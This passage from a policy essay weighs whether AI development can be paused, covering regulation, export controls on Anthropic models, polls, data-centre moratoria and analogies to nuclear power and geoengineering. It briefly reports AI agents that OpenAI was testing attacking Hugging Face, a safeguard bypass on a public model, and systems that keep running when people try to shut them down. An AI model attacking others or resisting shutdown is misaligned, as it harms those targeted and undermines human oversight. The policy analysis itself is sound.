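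No outside body ordered either pause or set conditions for ending it. OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart. Official inquiries came afterwards and have not so far stopped any training. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. More inquiries are likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, plan to examine how companies disclose safety incidents. More than two dozen members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, have also formed a group to investigate the causes of AI malfunctions.

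### The June order against two Anthropic models

The clearest refusal by an outside authority came a month before the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had not released Claude Mythos 5 widely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Claude Fable 5, a closely related model, was a public version with additional safeguards. Another company, which Gold (2026) identifies as Amazon in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, found a way around those safeguards and told the government. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models.

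On 12 June the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The licence had to come from the bureau that controls exports of sensitive technology (News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company switched off both models for its customers. Two weeks later the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely.

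The order restricted release and use but did not stop Anthropic from training new models. To get the controls lifted, though, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on the release of future models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first major use of export controls against AI models, as opposed to chips. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default, and Altman objected to the government choosing his customers.

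Officials could therefore block a frontier model within a day, using powers that Congress had granted to control exports. They didn't have to publish a safety standard first, and Anthropic had no set procedure for showing that it met one. Someone who worries about AI might welcome the speed, but an administration could use the same power to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic was already suing the government because the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to military supply chains.

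### Binding laws and a voluntary accord

Most other rules require companies to disclose information or manage risks, and leave them free to go ahead. The table includes one bill that has not become law.

| Rule | What it mainly acts on | Who can refuse permission |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Release in Europe, with some duties during training | The European Commission, usually after release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Companies' safety plans and incident reports | Nobody in advance |
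| Illinois's audit law | Companies' safety practices | Nobody in advance |
| Commerce Department order, June 2026 | Release and use | The department, through export licences |
| White House accord | Companies' internal controls | Nobody outside the company |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Training, release and internal use | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |

The European Union has the strongest of the laws now in force. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under its AI Act since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them. The strictest duties apply to models that could cause harm on a large scale, which the act presumes of any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can demand documents,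 test a model, and require a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. The largest fine it can impose is

max(€15 million, 0.03 · *T*)

where *T* is the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could have to pay €1.5 billion.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These are small for a company that spends billions on chips, so the law will probably work mainly by making incidents harder to keep secret. Illinois has a law requiring audits, which can give a company's critics and customers evidence of poor practice. An audit requirement does not give a regulator the power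 to withhold permission, as licensing does.

The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI. At the national level it has only the export powers and an accord that President Trump signed in September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press notes that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. A company that breaks the accord risks only disapproval from the president, its rivals and the public, whereas it can be fined for breaking New York's law. The accord therefore works like a norm, even though it is written and signed.

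Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes proposals in Congress for much stronger powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". The power over internal use matters because the attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was testing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency can protect the public. Their bill defines superintelligence partly by whether a system can accelerate AI research, break into secure systems and keep running when people try to shut it down. Some existing systems may already meet parts of that definition, so the bill could affect companies sooner than the word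 "superintelligence" suggests.

Lawmakers also disagree about whether a federal law should override state ones. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposed a proposal to override state rules for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, replied that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats are now rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws.

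Any of these bills would probably need Trump's signature. The Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each, so with every member voting they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, treats the likely veto as a reason to pass lighter rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Supporters of stricter rules think public pressure could change what can become law.

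### What the polls asked

Many Americans want AI to slow down. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent said AI had been developing "too fast". That question measures a general attitude, not whether people would accept a pause if it meant worse products or a stronger position for China, which is how Trump and many in the industry describe the choice.

In an NBC exit poll at the November elections, 23 percent of voters said AI and data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The question combined the two subjects, so someone worried about an electricity bill and someone worried about losing control of AI could have given the same answer. The poll also found that 76 percent would oppose a new data centre in their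 community.

A survey of 1,000 adults in August separates the motives better. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 65 percent opposed the construction of data centres in their communities, including 52 percent of Republicans. The researchers then asked people to explain their views in their own words:

| Concern | Share of respondents who raised it |
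|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

So most people who oppose a data centre do not give AI itself as their reason, but attitudes to AI and to data centres are still related. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* reports that in the network's exit poll, most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters opposed a data centre near them, while people who expected AI to help society were more open to one.

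A new group called Irreplaceable hopes to turn this unease into support for stopping frontier AI development altogether. In December it began a campaign costing at least $1 million, modelled on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear weapons production. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

### Towns that refuse data centres

Local opponents have already stopped construction in some places. Like opponents of the planned reactor in Wyhl, they need to win over only a town or a state. In November, 47 local and state measures on data centres were on ballots across the country, 21 of them in Ohio. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that 44 of the 47 went against data centres, one went in favour, and two were not yet decided. Voters in Piqua banned data centres within the city and removed three city commissioners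 who had approved one for Meta.

Some of the restrictions are moratoria and others are bans, but a moratorium can be a step towards a ban. California law did not let Moreno Valley ban data centres immediately, so in November the council stopped approving them for 45 days while it considered a permanent ban, according to KVCR News' *Moreno Valley, Riverside take steps to restrict data center development* (2026). Elsewhere, councils mostly want time to write rules. In North Carolina, 56 municipalities besides Mooresville have moratoria, according to WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026). Denton, Texas, adopted a 90-day moratorium in December.

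Texas shows how hard it can be to tell whether a pause is real. Governor Greg Abbott had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The campaign group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and officials had to shut down the system that granted them automatically. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only". She defeated him in November after promising a moratorium on construction.

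The economic argument for data centres is considerable. They contributed about $9.1 billion to Ohio's economy and supported 69,600 jobs there in 2025, including construction jobs, according to state chamber of commerce figures in WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. But many of the jobs end when construction does, and the people who pay higher electricity prices often don't benefit. CBS News also describes a Cornell University study that found the increase in energy costs in 2025 fell most heavily on poorer rural households.

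These fights affect training and use only indirectly, through the data centres that companies need for both. A town that refuses a data centre cannot control what the company trains in another one. In November, a developer abandoned plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in Aurora, Colorado, on the same evening that the council adopted a moratorium. It would have been the largest announced in the state. But OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026) reports that Microsoft had applied to build another one hours before the moratorium took effect. The council also left land further east open to future projects.

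Restrictions on new sites also do not affect most existing plans. Ohio has more than 200 data centres planned or under construction, and those with permits will probably go ahead largely as planned, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). A statewide rule would be harder to avoid. The group Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a 2027 vote on a constitutional ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. One of its organisers estimated in November that it had about 150,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). It needs signatures equal to a tenth of the votes cast in the latest election for governor, and high turnout in November raised that number from 413,387 to about 459,000.

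## Which lessons carry over to AI

Researchers compared geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials to learn whether people could also restrain AI. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts expects norms to be powerful for AI too, while his colleague Jeffrey Heninger expects more from ordinary regulation. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, warns that people in desperate circumstances may use a dangerous technology anyway.

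### Norms that depend on rules

Korzekwa thinks the world would be much safer if building AI in defiance of regulations seemed as villainous as building an unauthorised reactor or infecting people without approval. Medicine is the best evidence that such a norm can work in a large and profitable industry. Drug companies can earn billions from a new product, but they rarely defy the regulators and ethics boards that oversee their trials.

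A norm of obeying the rules restrains companies only as much as the rules do. Most AI laws so far require developers to publish plans and report incidents. A company could comply with all of them and still build a system that critics consider reckless. Korzekwa's lesson therefore applies best where a law can stop a company from going ahead. No such law enforces the AI companies' promises to slow down, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026.

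### Decades of ordinary regulation

In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that no American reactor begun after that year would open until 2023. The cause was regulation that made reactors too expensive, while other industries kept growing. The listener might instead have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Heninger thinks regulation could similarly hold back AI while other industries keep growing.

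The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett feared that enforcing a long halt would require a global police state. Research could also move to countries with fewer rules, and better methods might eventually let someone build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks, on a personal computer. Heninger replies that innovation usually depends on a few cities with the right people, money and institutions, and rarely moves elsewhere when regulation crushes it. Copying existing technology is much easier. For example, two of China's newest reactor designs descend from American and German experiments of the 1960s.

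Heninger's precedents are weaker than he makes them sound. American utilities stopped ordering reactors largely because demand for electricity slowed, while demand for AI is growing. France kept building reactors long afterwards. Researchers ran more challenge trials in the 2010s than in any of the three previous decades, although Heninger writes that regulation has almost eliminated them. Several outdoor geoengineering experiments have also gone ahead, despite his claim that opposition has prevented even research. The cases show that rules can slow a technology in one country for decades, but they provide much less evidence about whether the whole world could stop.

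Barnett accepts that existing institutions might sustain a pause for 50 years, but not for 1,000. Heninger replies that a police state would not last that long either unless each generation persuaded the next to keep it.

### Whether waiting is more dangerous

The blogger Scott Alexander raised a different objection. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, but thought that without AI there was at least a 50 percent chance of death or severe decline within a century because of engineered diseases, stagnation and tyranny. Heninger thinks those other dangers are real but much smaller than he estimated.

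Their disagreement affects how long a pause could be worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that AI causes a disaster if companies build it now, and *q* the chance if they wait *n* years and use the time to make it safer. Let *d* be the chance of some other disaster in a century without AI. If that danger is spread evenly over the century, and if safe AI would remove it, waiting improves the odds when

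(1 − *d*)^(*n*/100) · (1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*

The table sets *p* at 20 percent and shows how low *q* would have to be. The 5 percent column only illustrates a view closer to Heninger's.

| Length of pause | If *d* is 50% | If *d* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Below 14.3% | Below 19.6% |
| 30 years | Below 1.5% | Below 18.8% |
| 50 years | No reduction would be enough | Below 17.9% |

On Alexander's figures, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by more than about a quarter, but no reduction in that risk would make a fifty-year pause worthwhile. He thought that short, well-designed pauses could help a lot. He also expected the other dangers to take a few generations to become critical, which would make an early pause safer than the table suggests. If *d* is 5 percent, even a long pause needs to cut the risk from AI only slightly to be worthwhile.

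### Desperate circumstances

*The Great Downside Dilemma for Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) compares geoengineering with AGI. Either could greatly improve human life if it worked and might end civilisation if it failed. Spraying particles into the atmosphere could prevent much of the harm from warming. But if a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise quickly while people were already struggling to survive. AGI might end poverty and pollution, or kill everyone while pursuing a badly chosen goal.

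Baum considers a case in which AGI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, but humanity has a 60 percent chance of dying out without it. Launching the AGI could then look reasonable, just as a sick and penniless person might play Russian roulette for a million dollars. He concludes that reducing poverty, emissions and the risk of war would also make AGI less tempting.

The older cases give Baum's argument some support. France turned to reactors after oil prices quadrupled, Germany kept its last three running for an extra winter when Russian gas ran short, and Britain infected volunteers during a pandemic. But AI companies are building more capable systems in fairly ordinary times, partly because they expect to profit, and not out of desperation. Baum's argument is therefore more useful for predicting what governments might permit in a crisis than for explaining why companies build AI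 now.

### Where AI differs from the older cases

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history, many of them about weapons rather than power plants. Critics of the analogy often object that AI is software with thousands of uses, built mostly by private companies. Hatz thinks the comparison can still help, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. Some writers now draw lessons from AI for other technologies. *When Governance Lags*, by the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, does this for geoengineering.

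**The gains from AI go largely to the companies that build it.** A company can sell access to a model, but it can't charge the world for a cooler climate. Korzekwa expected AI's value to be easier to capture than that of reactors or geoengineering, and cited Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Disapproval that can stop a balloon flight probably won't deter investors with that much at stake, though a law might, as it did with the owners of Germany's reactors. Heninger adds that politicians hear grand promises about many technologies and can't know that AI's will come true. That is less reassuring once they can see AI's revenue. Geoengineering may also become more like AI as private money arrives. The Centre for Future Generations' *From moratorium to mandate* argues that Europe let private investment get ahead of the rules on AI and should not do the same with geoengineering.

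**AI is a large and well-funded field.** Climate scientists could keep geoengineering taboo when journals published fewer than one paper on it a year. Korzekwa doubts that this would work for AI, in which many people have already invested their careers. AI researchers could instead adopt a norm like that of medical researchers, who freely discuss deliberate infection but still seek approval before they do it. Fewer people also need to cooperate than the size of the field suggests, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or train the largest models.

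**A training run is hard to recognise.** Anyone can see a reactor under construction, but Korzekwa points out that a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. Baum wrote in 2014 that AGI would need no exotic materials, only a powerful enough computer. Frontier models now depend on many thousands of specialised chips, which gives governments something physical to control, as they control uranium. Hatz describes work by Baker, who thinks that if inspectors concentrated on chips, they could make the problem no harder than those nuclear arms control has already handled. But chips give off no radiation to detect, and once somebody publishes a trained model, others can copy it without repeating the training.

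**One system might do global harm.** If rules prevent nine out of ten reactors, they prevent roughly nine-tenths of the waste. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, preventing nine out of ten might not be nearly enough. Suppose ten developers could each build such a system, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

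With three developers, the risk falls to 27 percent, so limiting who can build the most capable systems would help a lot. Partial restraint could also give people time to prepare defences. Korzekwa raises the danger from a single system only as a possibility. If harm instead grows with how much AI is in use, the comparison with nuclear power works better.

**States compete.** Hatz cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and better safety measures can increase the risk by encouraging rivals to deploy immature systems sooner. Warnings can also encourage a race. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) describes Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible. The letter helped start an American race against a German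 programme that never became a sustained effort.

Rival countries sometimes hold back together. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) noted that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was still observing a moratorium on test explosions, although the treaty banning them had not taken effect. Those states already had working weapons, so they gave up less than a country would by stopping halfway to advanced AI. An agreement also has to look fair. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear materials, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. China would probably take the same view of an AI treaty that froze an American lead.

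**Development may continue without public release.** The nuclear industry lost skills when it stopped building reactors, but an AI company can keep improving a model privately. Restrictions on release would reduce the revenue that helps pay for training, but a rich company could keep training for some time. Korzekwa worries that a company might learn enough from selling safe systems to build dangerous ones. Rules would therefore have to cover training and internal use as well as release.

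### Approval by a review board

Korzekwa suggests considering boards like those that approve medical research, but he doesn't design one. An AI developer might have to submit a plan before training a model much more capable than its last. The plan would describe the possible harms, the safeguards, and the results that would make the developer stop. A board of outsiders could then review the evidence at each stage before the developer made the model more capable or gave it access to more tools. In some challenge trials, a safety committee must similarly approve each increase in the dose.

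The safety record of challenge trials supports the idea of board review, but boards have no agreed limit on risk, and fear of blame can make them refuse too much. A board that an AI company appointed and paid might instead approve too much.

Consent is a bigger obstacle. A volunteer can agree to catch malaria, but members of the public can't each consent to a training run that might endanger everyone. The Zika panel had a similar worry about volunteers' partners, who could be put at risk without having agreed to it. An AI board would face that problem in almost every serious case, so informed consent, the central idea of medical ethics, would be of little use.

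### A licence from a safety regulator

Under licensing, a government agency would decide instead of a board, using published standards. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes basing such a system on the American agencies that approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, and argues that Congress could constitutionally create one for frontier AI. Approval would come long before an emergency, whereas the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 blocked two finished AI models.

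A developer would have to show that its system met the standard, instead of the regulator having to prove the system dangerous. Hatz describes a proposal by Wasil and colleagues that would require a company to show that certain risks stay below preset limits. The company might also have to keep a dangerous model off outside networks and prevent anyone from copying it. Other works in Hatz's review recommend inspections during development, mandatory incident reports, and insurance against large accidents.

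American nuclear power offers some support, since plants became more reliable after regulators tightened the rules on training and equipment. But the industry also suffered from rules that changed during construction and from ALARA, the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", which didn't clearly define when exposure was low enough. An AI regulator could avoid the first problem by judging each project under the rules in force when the developer applied, unless a serious new danger appeared.

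Safety requirements with no stopping point would be harder to avoid in AI than in nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could put a dollar value on avoided radiation because engineers can measure radiation. Nobody has a comparable unit for the chance that an AI agent escapes its test environment, so an AI regulator might end up asking every company to match the precautions of the most cautious one, however little those precautions achieved. The commission has also usually written rules slowly, which would be another difficulty in regulating AI.

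Aviation may be a better model in one respect. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design, then separately approves a factory to produce copies. Copies of an AI model are identical, so one approval could cover millions of users. But developers often retrain models or give them new tools, so the regulator would have to decide which changes were large enough to require another approval.

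### A moratorium that can end

Herzog and Parson studied twelve moratoria, on activities ranging from whaling to human cloning, and distinguished three purposes:

- **Managing a risk.** People stop an activity while they study its dangers and develop controls.
- **Settling for less than a ban.** Opponents think the activity is wrong whatever its risks, but lack the support to prohibit it.
- **Helping negotiations.** Each side gives up moves that might tempt it but would make an agreement harder to reach.

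People want to pause AI for these different reasons, so they would disagree about when to resume. Good safety tests might satisfy someone worried about accidents, but not someone who objects to machines replacing human work at all. A government hoping for a treaty might want to wait until its rivals had signed.

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research is the best precedent for managing a risk. Researchers stopped the worrying experiments but could still work on ways to contain them. The first controls were strict, and authorities later relaxed them without mishap. A later pause on experiments with dangerous viruses went worse. Herzog and Parson think it favoured the researchers' interests too much. Critics found the controls that followed too permissive, and after well-publicised laboratory accidents American funding agencies imposed a broader moratorium. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 risk favouring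 the company's interests in a similar way, because the company decided when it was safe to resume.

An AI moratorium would probably require developers to stop training models above a certain size, let inspectors check how they used their chips, and continue safety research on smaller models. For geoengineering, Parson and David Keith proposed two limits. Small experiments could go ahead, very large ones could not, and governments would decide about those in between as they learned more. Governments could set similar limits on the computing power used in training, but the limits would weaken over time. If better methods made training *g* times as efficient each year, a run at a fixed limit *C* would after *t* years be worth

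*C* · *g*^*t*

at the original efficiency. With *g* at 3, it would be worth nine times as much after two years. Heninger expects such progress to slow during a long pause because money and talent would go elsewhere, but a short pause would not have much of that effect.

Geoengineering provides a warning about how a moratorium ends. The countries that adopted Decision X/33 in 2010 never agreed on what would count as "effective" controls. Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* uses this example to argue against a negotiated moratorium. It adds that the 1982 pause in commercial whaling has become a ban in practice, and that a moratorium might restrain only the countries that were already acting responsibly. It argues for an informal norm that deployment is premature. McLaren and Corry (2025) argue instead that the permissive, science-first approach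 has failed, and that an agreement not to deploy might make responsible research possible.

An informal norm looks too weak for AI, where companies have much more to gain by breaking it. A moratorium would need precise conditions, such as passing specified tests of whether a model stays within its permissions, and someone other than the developers to judge whether they are met. Herzog and Parson suggested a renewable initial term of about ten years for geoengineering. AI moves so fast that a year or two seems more sensible. If the moratorium expired unless governments renewed it, its supporters would have to keep making their case. This would prevent an accidental permanent ban, but it would also let a single government end the pause by refusing to renew it.

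### What successful restraint can cost

When people give up a technology, they usually use something else, which may be worse. The deaths from coal plants that reactors could have replaced are a problem for Heninger's reassuring account of the decades after 1978. Those decades looked normal partly because nobody could see which deaths a reactor would have prevented. A future without advanced AI might look just as normal while people died of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. Nobody can say how many people that would be, because the cures don't exist yet.

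A rule that restricted only new AI models could keep people using older models with weaker safeguards, or models from less careful developers, much as slower construction of new reactors after Chernobyl kept old ones running. Extending the rule to old models could reduce this problem, but customers would then lose services they depend on.

Bad rules can also last a long time. American regulators kept ALARA for about fifty years before proposing to drop it. Public anger after an accident may make bad rules more likely. Korzekwa thinks that Chernobyl was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly but that much of the public took it as a reason to abolish them. After an AI disaster, legislators might likewise ban whatever kind of system was in the news and leave a more dangerous one alone.

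People who think AI could cause human extinction reply that humanity could recover from most of these losses but not from extinction. Their argument depends on how likely extinction from AI is. If the risk from AI were 1 percent instead of 20, and the risk of other disasters were 5 percent a century, a ten-year pause would have to cut the risk from AI roughly in half to offset the risk of other disasters during those years. This calculation leaves out the people who would die during the pause from diseases AI might have cured.
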